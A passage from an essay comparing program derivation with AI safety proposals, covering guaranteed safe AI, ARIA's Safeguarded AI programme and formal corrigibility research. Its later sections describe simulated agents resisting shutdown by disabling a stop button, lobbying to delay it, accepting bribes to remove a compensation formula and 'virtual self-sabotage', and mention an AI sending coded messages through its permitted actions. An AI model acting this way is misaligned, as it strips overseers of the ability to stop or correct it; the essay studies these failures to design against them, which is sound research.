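Wayne makes a similar economic argument about more recent software in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* Microsoft's IronFleet project took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of verified code, or about four lines per calendar day. Wayne argues that types, tests and careful reviews can make a program 90, 95 or 99 percent correct for far less, and that fully proving code correct is a waste of money for most of the industry.

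However, Wayne also describes checking designs with a model checker, which hasn't spread either, even though it takes much less effort than proving code and engineers who try it tend to become enthusiastic. Wayne, who teaches such methods for a living, thinks most programmers avoid them because they distrust anything that isn't code and assume their diagrams are good enough. If he is right, a lack of need can't fully explain the limited adoption.

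Hoare's own figures also leave room for doubt. Programmers told him that they spent nearly half their time correcting errors, so software had become reliable at considerable expense. The argument about mosquitoes also depends on people using programs in predictable ways. Hoare says that normal testing and operation execute less than a fifth of the code in a large system. An attacker can search the rest for errors that ordinary users would never meet, and may need to find only one. Hoare recommended formal methods for the parts that control how processes share resources, where an error can stay hidden for years and then cost millions.

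### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) raised a more fundamental objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They agreed that programming resembles mathematics, but thought that advocates of verification had misunderstood how mathematics works. Mathematicians rarely write out formal deductions. They explain a proof to colleagues, who retell it in their own words, generalize it and use it elsewhere, and confidence in the proof grows as they do. Mistakes still get through. Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results, and neither could find the error in the other's proof. Opinion shifted only when a third group supported the Americans.

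De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs of programs can't go through this process because they are too long, shallow and dull for anyone to sketch for a friend. They didn't object to proofs of short algorithms, which people do read, but they denied that a large system is just a collection of algorithms. By one estimate, more than half the code of a production system consisted of user interfaces and error messages. The payroll of the French national railways involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Such details also weaken Gries's comparison with physics, because a payroll program has to handle every pay rate, whereas a physicist can often ignore air resistance.

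*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) predicted that a big verification would not be the sum of many small ones, and that if anyone ever built an automatic verifier and ran it on a real program, the message "will never read 'VERIFIED'". Both predictions were wrong. The developers of the software for Paris Métro Line 14 proved all of its roughly 28,000 separate obligations. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton reports that when Harry Lewis chose the 1979 paper for a book of classics in computer science, one of Lewis's colleagues complained that it went too far.

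Machine-checked proof also reduced how much of a proof people have to read. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in which the proof assistant Coq checked every step. To rely on it, a mathematician can read the statement and the definitions and trust a fairly small checking program for the rest. Social processes still matter, because people have to agree that the statement means what they think it means.

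MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) recounts the history of this dispute and includes a case that shows how such agreement can fail. British defence researchers had designed a microprocessor called VIPER, which its promoters described as mathematically proven. Charter Technologies, which had licensed the design, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, claiming that the proof fell short of this description. Charter went out of business before a court could decide what counts as a proof.

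Another of the 1979 arguments applies more strongly to derivation than to verification. De Millo and colleagues held that comparing a program with its specification is useful only if the two have independent origins. A derived program comes from its specification, so if a payroll specification omits a pay rate, the program will omit it too, even if every step of the derivation is valid. Derivation prevents coding errors, but somebody has to find the missing rate another way, such as by running the program and checking its results against last month's payslips.

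Dijkstra and these critics agreed that a tiny change to a program can have huge effects. Dijkstra concluded that programmers must calculate, because they can't extrapolate from tests, whereas his critics concluded that proof was hopeless, because programs change constantly and changing a single line might invalidate a proof. Their disagreement turns on how much of a proof a typical change invalidates, which depends on the method. Adding a third process to the small Owicki-Gries example made all four assertions wrong, but the MIT researchers reused one set of proofs for 80 primes. Practitioners rated proof maintenance as the least difficult obstacle, which also counts against the critics, although people whose proofs kept breaking may have given up before the survey.

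### The machine and the programmer's understanding

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). We can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is physical, and only observation can tell us how a physical object behaves. A proof that a program ends with x = 3, for example, assumes that the assignment x := 3 puts 3 into x, and logic can't establish that a particular chip will do this.

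Ten computer scientists, including Gries, wrote an angry letter about the journal's decision to publish the article. Yet most advocates of proof could accept the distinction, because they had always reasoned about a mathematical model of the machine. David Parnas described the practical consequence in his 1989 reply to Dijkstra: engineers use mathematics to check a design and tests to check that the mathematics fits the device, and no branch of engineering treats these as alternatives. Hall also said that proof, like testing, can't guarantee correctness. Although Fetzer's argument shows why proof can't replace testing, it doesn't explain why programmers use so little mathematics, since bridge builders also work with physical objects and calculate all the time.

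The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur proposed in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how each part of the program relates to the world, why they wrote it as they did and how to adapt it when needs change. He thought no text could fully convey this knowledge. He described a group that wanted to extend another group's compiler and had the complete code, extensive documentation and access to the original programmers. Even so, several of the group's proposals were patches that would have spoiled the design. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

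On this view, a derivation records the wrong things, or at least too few. It shows why the loop in the square root program stops at b = a + 1, but not why somebody wanted a square root or what they might want next year. An advocate could answer that a derivation preserves some of the reasons, while most programs come with no record of any. Working out a derivation also builds understanding, but a programmer can get much of that benefit by writing a precise specification without the proof. Hall and Wayne both report that writing the specification alone exposes many errors.

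### What should have raised adoption

If one of these explanations is right, adoption should have risen when the obstacle it describes became smaller.

| Supposed obstacle | What should have raised adoption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of training | Courses in calculation | Hundreds of students a year took one in the 1980s, and industry did not take up derivation |
| Lack of tools | Better provers and checkers | Model checking spread and proofs about code became cheaper, but derivation by hand did not recover |
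| Lack of need | Applications in which rare errors are very costly | Companies used proof for trains, cryptography and access control, and seldom for ordinary software |
| Unreadable proofs | Proofs that people can read | Companies relied on tens of thousands of machine-checked obligations, which few people would ever read |
| The gap between proof and machine | Tests to check the mathematical model | Developers combined proof with testing, but only on a few kinds of system |
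| Understanding matters more than proof | Methods that clarify a design without proof | Specification helped at IBM, FeliCa and Amazon, but Z later faded at IBM |

The prediction about training was never fairly tested. Only a few hundred students a year were trained, in a profession that Dijkstra put at a million people, and most of those students went to work with colleagues who could not have read a derivation. The beginners at FeliCa show that training can work when an employer wants it, but they learned to write specifications, which is easier than learning to find invariants.

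Differences in need explain the record best. They explain why the same company would prove one component correct and only test the next, which a general lack of education does not. They explain less well why model checking and design specification reached only some ordinary projects, even though these methods take little enough effort to be worthwhile there. Habit and lack of training probably matter more in those cases.

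Need and cost together explain why proof stayed in a few niches, but not why most teams within those niches preferred tools that check code to calculating the code by hand. The order of work may be the reason. A team can add a type checker or a model checker to a project already under way, and drop it if it doesn't help. But to derive a program, the team needs a fairly stable specification before it writes the first line, and every later change to the code has to go back through the derivation.

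## The proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees

To derive a program, a team has to build it from its specification. Under guaranteed safe AI, developers may instead train an AI however they like, as long as somebody can prove that its outputs will keep the world within agreed limits.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its name and general form. The seventeen contributors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had all published their own versions. They objected to relying on tests for much the same reason as Dijkstra. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Relying on tests also means assuming that conditions will stay the same. A self-driving car that has driven a million miles without trouble may still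 have trouble once other drivers learn to push in front of it.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. One distribution would be enough for a die with known odds, but we rarely know the odds of what a person will do. The model can therefore include many distributions, and the proof has to hold for each of them.

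The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. For each policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and each world model, it gives a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The *verifier* calculates or bounds this number and produces a certificate that others can check. The system passes if the result falls within a permitted range.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British research programme, gives the typical form of a certificate:

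```
for every θ in Θ:   l(θ) ≤ P(B at time t₁, given A at time t₀) ≤ u(θ)
```

Here θ ranges over the circumstances that the certificate covers, A is a precondition and B is a postcondition. If both bounds are 1, this becomes the familiar claim that a program started with A true will end with B true. Dalrymple's example of a safety specification similarly requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

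Such a bound holds only relative to the world model, but Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier proves safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and one step a minute, this lower bound is about 87 percent for a day and practically zero for a year. Dijkstra worried about programs with many components because of the same arithmetic. The bound is pessimistic, since a wrong prediction often does no harm, but a guarantee for long use needs either an extremely reliable model or a way to stop when the model fails.

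### A gatekeeper for a tank

Suppose an AI must keep a chemical tank at or below 50 degrees. Every minute it proposes an action u, the number of degrees to heat the tank, with negative values for cooling. According to the world model, the temperature T then changes by u plus some amount d between −1 and 2. The model gives no probabilities for d.

A gatekeeper allows an action only if T + u + d ≤ 50 for every possible d. The worst case is d = 2, so the condition is T + u ≤ 48. We get the same condition by calculating the weakest precondition for T ≤ 50 of the assignment T := T + u + d, where d can take any value in its range.

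At 45 degrees, the action u = 2 leads to a temperature between 46 and 49, so it passes. The action u = 4 leads to a temperature between 48 and 51, so the gatekeeper rejects it, although most of that range is safe.

Rejecting an action is not enough, because the tank can warm up without help. At 50 degrees, doing nothing could take it to 52. The system therefore needs a backup controller, which always cools by 3. It takes the temperature from T to somewhere between T − 4 and T − 1, so the tank gets at least one degree cooler. Each step of the whole system is now a guarded choice:

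```
if  T + u ≤ 48 → T := T + u + d
▯   T + u > 48 → T := T − 3 + d
fi
```

The invariant is T ≤ 50, and the proof has three obligations:

1. The tank starts at or below 50 degrees.
2. An action that passes the check keeps it there, by the calculation above.
3. The backup keeps it there, because T − 1 is then at most 49.

By induction, the tank never exceeds 50 degrees as long as the model is right. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chose u, so it holds even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands, and even if it is trying to overheat the tank.

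In this example the backup works at once, so every safe temperature is also recoverable. If the cooling took a minute to start, the tank could first warm by another 2 degrees. The gatekeeper would then have to keep the tank at or below 48 degrees, and would reject u = 2 at 45 degrees because the result might be 49. Dalrymple describes a general version of this scheme, the black-box simplex architecture. Before each action, the verifier checks that the backup could still make the system safe after that action. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, since the previous check showed that it can make the system safe from its current state.

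The tank's model is a sound overapproximation if it allows for everything the real tank can do, and possibly more. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) points out that such a model has to be right but doesn't have to be exact. It can guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 without predicting the temperature. But too much caution makes the model useless. If engineers allowed d to be as high as 5, the gatekeeper would reject all heating at 45 degrees. The backup would also no longer guarantee safety, because the model would allow the tank to warm by 2 degrees even while the backup was cooling it.

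A gatekeeper also restricts only what the specification covers. At 45 degrees, an AI that chooses whole numbers from −3 to 3 has seven permitted actions, and it could use its choices to send a coded message. Ammann proposes proving that only one output meets the specification, so that the AI can only give that answer or withhold it. This would work better for a mathematical question than for controlling the tank, where several actions can be safe.

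### Where the match with program derivation breaks

| Program derivation | Guaranteed safe AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for what each command does | World model | Language designers decide what := means, but nobody decides how a patient or a power grid behaves |
| Precondition and postcondition | Safety specification | It covers effects outside the computer, allows probabilities and leaves out most of what the AI is for |
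| Invariant | Set of recoverable states | Very little |
| Proof by the programmer | Certificate from the verifier | An untrusted AI can find the proof, because a small program checks it |
| Calculation of the program from its specification | No counterpart required | Developers can train the AI before anybody proves anything |

The world model also resembles the rely condition, which Cliff Jones introduced for concurrent programs to describe what other processes may do. Programmers can write those processes to satisfy the rely condition, but nobody can make the weather around a tank satisfy a world model.

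Guaranteed safe AI in its general form is closer to verification than to derivation, because it doesn't require anyone to derive the AI from its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues do list correct-by-construction synthesis, in which a solver derives a program from logical constraints, as related work, and they note that automated planners can produce plans that satisfy a safety specification from the outset. But for an AI that nobody can interpret, they would check the outputs. This removes one likely reason teams avoided derivation, since engineers could retrain the tank's AI every day without changing the proof.

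### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are independent, so level 4 means something different on each.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
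| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
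| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten and comprehensive | A method that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures are most likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
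| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The tank has a level 3 world model, a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier. The division program comes close to a level 5 world model, because its specification refers only to the program's variables and so holds regardless of what happens outside the computer.

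Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

Moving up the specification scale looks harder. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of only one word, "harm". An event harms somebody if it causes an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. To apply this definition, somebody has to choose the default and put a value on every outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues call doing so in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

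### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

A year earlier, two of the contributors had made a stronger claim. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called mathematical proof the only path that guarantees control over an AI more capable than people. Even a superintelligent machine can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and cheap hardware can check its proofs even if nobody trusts the machine. In a talk later that year, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark said that harm should be impossible "according to the laws of physics".

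Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys the receiving machine's rules, and the machine checks the proof before running the program. Necula originally used this for modest properties such as type safety. They want processors that run only programs that come with a proof of meeting agreed safety standards, and similar locks on drones and DNA synthesisers. A terrorist group trying to release an engineered virus would then need proofs of safety to use the AI that designs molecules, the data centre, the synthesiser and the drones.

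Tegmark and Omohundro expected most of the powerful programs in such a world to be ordinary code, because neural networks looked too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover algorithms, and AI would turn these into code with proofs. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro also thought it was often better to create code and proof together than to prove finished code. This is Dijkstra's method with a machine in place of the programmer, and it is much closer to derivation than the 2024 framework is. According to Tegmark's later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, his team was applying the approach to the messaging app Signal by November 2025.

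Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI because a hostile AI will very likely find a hole in any complex system that has no proof of safety. That is plausible for large programs, since an attacker can search for the rare errors that Hoare thought ordinary users could ignore. But the argument shows at most that proof is necessary, not that it is sufficient, because a proof rules out only the attacks that its model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs about the hardware too, which makes their plan much larger.

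Critics also object that the real world is too complicated to model. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro replied that engineers are *designing* these systems, so they can choose designs they know how to verify. Chip designers, for example, follow design rules that give strong guarantees about how their chips will behave.

Omohundro applied this to the DNA synthesiser. Predicting which sequences are dangerous is a hard problem in biology, but a biosafety board could list permitted sequences, and engineers would have to prove only that the machine can't make anything else. Ammann proposed modelling whether any protein from a virus could help the virus enter a human cell, which would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Omohundro's version needs a much simpler proof, but the board still has to judge the sequences, and researchers who need a new one have to wait for approval.

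The industrial record supports Omohundro on this point, since Praxis designed SPARK for proof and Amazon's engineers designed their new authorization engine for it too. The record gives less support to his claim that De Millo and colleagues' 1979 paper set computer science back by decades. Companies used proof when a customer such as RATP wanted it, regardless of what academics had written.

### Why supporters expect a better outcome than in the 1980s

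Supporters expect AI to do much of the skilled work that people once had to do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that would extract definitions and theorems from the scientific literature, translate them into formal language and try to prove them, learning from each success. Ammann expects an AI assistant to draft parts of a world model, suggest corrections and look for surprising cases, while human experts check the result. Proving is safer to hand over than modelling, because a proof checker will reject a bad proof. If the tank's model should have let d rise to 3, only a measurement or somebody who knew the tank would reveal the mistake.

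They also expect to spread the work over many AI models. Developers have to repeat a set of safety tests for each new model, but they can reuse a specification and a world model. Alstom's metros and the 80 primes of Fiat Cryptography show that such reuse can make the effort worthwhile. But it helps only when many systems operate in similar surroundings, and a model of a tank is no use for a power grid.

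Finally, the proof has to cover only safety. The tank's specification doesn't require the tank to produce anything, so the backup controller could satisfy it by cooling forever. Engineers can improve the AI's performance by ordinary training and testing without changing the proof. The developers of iFACTS benefited from a similar restriction, since they mostly aimed to rule out run-time errors.

Ammann accepts that the method won't work everywhere. It suits electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand fairly well, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, and about powerful near-future AI when they argue that it is important.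 I think this criticism of the broadest claims is fair, though a gatekeeper on a power grid would be valuable even if chatbots had none.

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a running system would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. That is wrong because a guarantee can depend on assumptions that may fail while the system runs. The tank's guarantee depends on d staying between −1 and 2, and a monitor can detect when it doesn't, although perhaps only after the tank has overheated. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project, something a British government agency was already planning.

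### What became of Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in April 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that the agency compared its goal to safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation.

Dalrymple's original plan had three parts. Researchers would build a language for world models, specifications and certificates, along with a program to check the certificates. A machine-learning team would adapt frontier models, the most capable AI models available, to help scientists write world models, to search for proofs and to train controllers that are easy to verify. Other teams would then apply the method to problems such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials.

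Dalrymple also hoped to persuade the main players in AI to use the most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. In his simplified model of their choices, this could work if the transition took less than 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI.

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part, and had offered up to five teams three and a half months to write full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year was more capable than he had expected. He no longer saw much value in a dedicated team, because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". He would probably have chosen none of the applicants anyway. ARIA moved the £18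 million to the tools.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in the physical world, which were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA explained on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than it projected, disproving its hypothesis that high-risk systems "might not be made openly available". The first-phase projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. This is useful groundwork, but it is far from a gatekeeper that runs a supply chain.

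Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, starts from a different problem, which is that AI agents write software much faster than anybody can verify it. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of agents produce code and proofs together. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and shifted the emphasis to making society more resilient.

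The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites tests on unmanned and other vehicles in HACMS, a program led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Dalrymple had suggested starting with a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air-traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

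This brings the programme closer to work where formal methods have already succeeded. ARIA cancelled the parts that would have built gatekeepers and tested them in the physical world, so the change isn't evidence that they fail. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA has since moved Safeguarded AI into a research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere, and now accepts applications on a rolling basis to build verified components. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the original 22 theory projects as closed, though some may have reached their planned end.

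## The proposal to derive only small safety mechanisms

A gatekeeper needs a model of everything its AI might affect. In late 2021 Koen Holtman, who had learned program derivation at Eindhoven in the 1990s, argued for the much smaller target of deriving one safety mechanism at a time, with a proof that holds whatever learning algorithm the AI uses. He made this case in comments on Adam Shimi's essay *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*. Shimi, who had done his doctorate in a formal methods laboratory, disagreed with almost all of Holtman's argument.

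### Holtman and Shimi's exchange

Shimi's essay argued that AI alignment researchers have to solve a problem before the technology that causes it exists, so they can't just try things and fix what fails. Holtman objected that engineers don't rely on trial and error alone, since they do the calculations for a bridge before building it and avoid designs too complicated to analyse.

Holtman decided against an academic career in formal methods in the late 1990s. He thought academics had too little interest in going beyond toy problems, since working on a problem too big for a conference paper rarely helped anyone's career, and neither industry nor its regulators were asking for more. He went into internet engineering and industrial research, where his training in formal methods often helped him design things and write clearer specifications.

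He proposed that AI researchers follow Dijkstra's order of work, usually without a theorem prover. They would choose a single safety property, state it mathematically, and develop the mechanism and its proof together. He valued the mathematics mainly as an aid to thinking. A loop can be easier to understand from its invariant than from its code, and a designer can write the invariant before any of the code.

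Shimi called formal methods "abysmally slow" and "abysmally weak" for this job. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, had taken researchers two years and still didn't cover the whole language. He granted that deriving by hand might be ten or even a hundred times faster than working in a proof assistant, but that would still be far slower than ordinary software development, let alone machine learning.

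He also wrote that specifying alignment would be about as hard as proving P ≠ NP, which complexity theorists had failed to do for decades. Holtman answered that nobody should try to specify all human goals at once. Shimi replied that useful safety properties were incredibly hard to specify too, and asked for counterexamples.

Holtman had said that derivation helps most with programs such as concurrent and distributed ones, which the Owicki-Gries method addresses, because trial and error works so badly for them. Shimi drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the most advanced distributed algorithms in use are probably shorter and simpler than a student's second or third programming project, yet are tremendously hard to prove correct. He saw no reason to expect success with the most complex program ever built.

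Holtman denied that AI code is so complex. A few lines of pseudocode can describe most learning algorithms, whereas a web browser or a compiler is enormous. That is true of the code that trains a network, but short training code does not necessarily make the trained network easier to prove things about. Holtman's proposal avoids this problem because it requires no proofs about what the network has learned.

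He also noted that most of the millions of lines of code in a modern aircraft belong to the entertainment system. The safety-critical parts are much smaller and run on separate, unconnected hardware, which helps make proofs about them possible. This is a good argument for small mechanisms if they can be kept separate from the rest of the system. Holtman had written two years earlier that an off switch is easy to protect in a self-driving car, whose designers can make sure the car can't damage it, but hard to protect from an AI that can build or take over new equipment. He thought any sufficiently advanced AI with an internet connection could do that.

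They also disagreed about who would use the results. Shimi thought DeepMind and perhaps OpenAI might adopt a proven method, but their competitors would not. He also thought a two-year delay would deter even careful companies, because they could lose the race to a less careful one. Holtman replied that researchers should do the two years of work in advance and publish the designs. A company could then add a finished mechanism to its learning algorithm in much less time and without advanced mathematics. This answers the objection about delay if the mechanism fits the AI that companies end up building.

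Shimi's complaint about slowness has weakened the most over time. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to automate the proofs and leave people with the problem of specifying the right properties. He also thinks writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand, a more optimistic view than Shimi's.

Holtman eventually answered the request for examples with a list of 13 papers, three of them his own. Several concern *corrigibility*, meaning that an AI doesn't resist when authorised people try to correct it or switch it off.

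### A stop button with compensation

Suppose an agent chooses its actions to maximize its expected total reward. It gets 10 for continuing its work and 2 for shutting down tidily when stopped. It can disable the stop button, which reduces its reward by 1. If it expects people to press the button, it expects 9 from disabling it and 2 from leaving it alone, so it disables the button even if it has no fear of death.

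Now we give the agent a compensation of 8 when people press the button. Being stopped is then worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as carrying on, and disabling the button would leave the agent 1 worse off. The amount has to be exact, as the table shows.

| Compensation | Nobody presses | People press | Agent disables the button | Agent pays 1 to get it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
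| 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 13 |

With a compensation of 12, the agent would do better by provoking people into stopping it. A fixed compensation of 8 would also become too high as the work progressed. If half the work were done and carrying on were worth only 5, the right amount would be 3. Stuart Armstrong published a proposal in 2015 to have the agent calculate the amount itself when somebody presses the button.

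### The list of 2015

In the same year Armstrong, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Corrigibility*, which set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents that it builds, including its own successors, also obey shutdown commands.
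5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

They then proved that the designs they had considered did not meet the fourth requirement, and concluded that the problem remained wide open.

One design also gave the agent a reason to gamble. Its compensation was what the agent could expect to earn given that the button isn't pressed. Suppose the agent makes a bet and builds a small arm that presses the button if the agent loses. The button now stays unpressed only if the agent wins, so after a loss the agent is compensated as if it had won. Holtman (2019) simulated this in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, using a bet that either doubled one step's production or reduced it to zero. The agent with the 2015 formula took the bet even with a 30 percent chance of winning.

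Holtman's formula calculates both values from the situation the agent is actually in when the button is pressed:

compensation = V(normal goal) − V(stopping goal)

Here V is the total reward that an agent with the given goal can expect from that moment on. A lost bet now counts as a loss, and Holtman's agent declined the bet when its chance of winning was below 50 percent.

He tested the formula on a simulated car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 and each electric car earns it 1. After the sixth step, people press a button, and from then on each petrol car loses the agent 2. The agent can also build one car fewer in a step and use the resources to lobby for a later press. Without compensation, it lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. When each act of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, people never pressed the button during the 25 steps. With compensation, the agent built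 petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on, however effective lobbying was.

### What Holtman proved

The proof covers far more than the car factory, and its core works backwards from the button press, much like a weakest precondition calculation.

- *After the press*, the compensation is a fixed amount that no later action can change. Adding the same number to every option doesn't affect which is best, so the agent acts exactly like one that has only the stopping goal.
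- *At the press*, the best available total is V(stopping goal) plus the compensation, which comes to V(normal goal). In the example, 2 + 8 = 10.
- *Before the press*, every future in which people press the button is therefore worth as much as if the agent could carry on with its normal goal. The agent acts exactly like one that has only the normal goal.

This establishes the first and fifth requirements under three assumptions. The agent must always be able to keep its reward function intact, and its best actions must do so. Rewards must not depend on which goal the agent's computer holds. The outside world's behavior must not depend on it either.

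The other requirements have weaker support. The agent is indifferent to the button, so even a small side benefit can lead it to tamper with the button. If dismantling the button takes no effort and yields spare parts worth 0.5, dismantling it is worth 10.5, compared with 10 for leaving it alone. In the simulation, the agent pressed or disabled the button as soon as doing so raised that step's production by 1 percent. Holtman therefore relies on engineers to make tampering difficult, for example by having the agent stop unless it keeps receiving permission messages signed with a private key that it doesn't know.

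Holtman argues that the agent will usually prefer to build helpers that it can stop, since it may need them for something else later. He expects this of advanced AI but does not prove it, and he gives a counterexample, a helper that makes only petrol engines. The stopping goal penalises finished petrol cars, not engines, so the agent has no direct incentive to make this helper stoppable.

The agent also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. In one simulation it did not give up even one car to save the electric production line, and after the press it soon had nothing to build with. Holtman added a sixth requirement, that the agent preserve whatever it will need after the press, and enforced it with a large penalty.

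Even the assumption that the agent will keep its reward function intact can fail. When a visitor to the simulated factory offered the agent six extra petrol cars to remove the compensation formula, it accepted. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the necessary bribe to about 5,000 cars, but would also make the agent easier to blackmail.

### A gap in the proof and a new hazard

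The best evidence for Holtman's view of formal methods is in an appendix to the 2019 paper. He could not complete the proof without assuming that the outside world's behavior does not depend on which goal is stored in the agent's computer. So he asked whether an agent could make that assumption false, and whether it would gain by doing so.

Suppose the agent builds a device that inspects its computer and sabotages the shutdown if the stopping goal is the only goal it finds there. The real agent's computer always holds the complete reward function, which contains both goals and the compensation, so the device never goes off. But V(stopping goal) is calculated for an imaginary agent that has only the stopping goal, for which the device would go off. If this lowers the value from 2 to 0, the compensation rises to 10. Being stopped is then worth 2 + 10 = 12, and the agent gains by getting people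 to press the button.

Holtman called this *virtual self-sabotage*. The agent in his simulator also built the device and lobbied for an earlier press. He repaired the formula by calculating both values for imaginary agents whose computers hold the same complete reward function as the real agent's. The device then has nothing to detect, and the proof needs only the assumption that the agents concerned keep their reward functions intact. Holtman found the device by examining the missing step in the proof, and a tester probably would not have thought of it.

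Holtman's work also supports Shimi's objection about specifications. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the stop button with a terminal through which people can give the agent a new reward function at any time. Holtman proves that, while the terminal works, the agent always takes the action that would be best if its current reward function lasted forever. A second theorem shows that the agent is indifferent to who controls the terminal in future, but it requires a condition on how the terminal is shielded that he found "surprisingly difficult to translate back into unambiguous natural language". By then he had also found an agent that provably met all six requirements but could still lobby people for other reasons, so the requirements were incomplete even though the proofs were sound.

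### Formal work in 2025 and 2026

Holtman's compensation needs an agent that calculates the value of its future under an explicit reward function. The language models behind most current AI agents don't choose their outputs this way, so engineers would have no obvious place to add the compensation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a step towards other designs by using the AI's own predictions to convert any goal into one under which the AI accepts updates. This method can work for agents that learn without an explicit model of the world. The *off-switch game* (2017) shows that an AI will accept shutdown if it is trying to satisfy a person's preferences and is unsure what they are, but getting an AI to try to satisfy those preferences is an unsolved problem.

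*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces indifference with a ranking. The agent has five objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing its task. The weights ensure that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher objective, so the agent would no longer dismantle the button for spare parts worth 0.5. But somebody has to define deference, truthfulness and low impact precisely enough for a machine to score them, which is harder than defining a button press.

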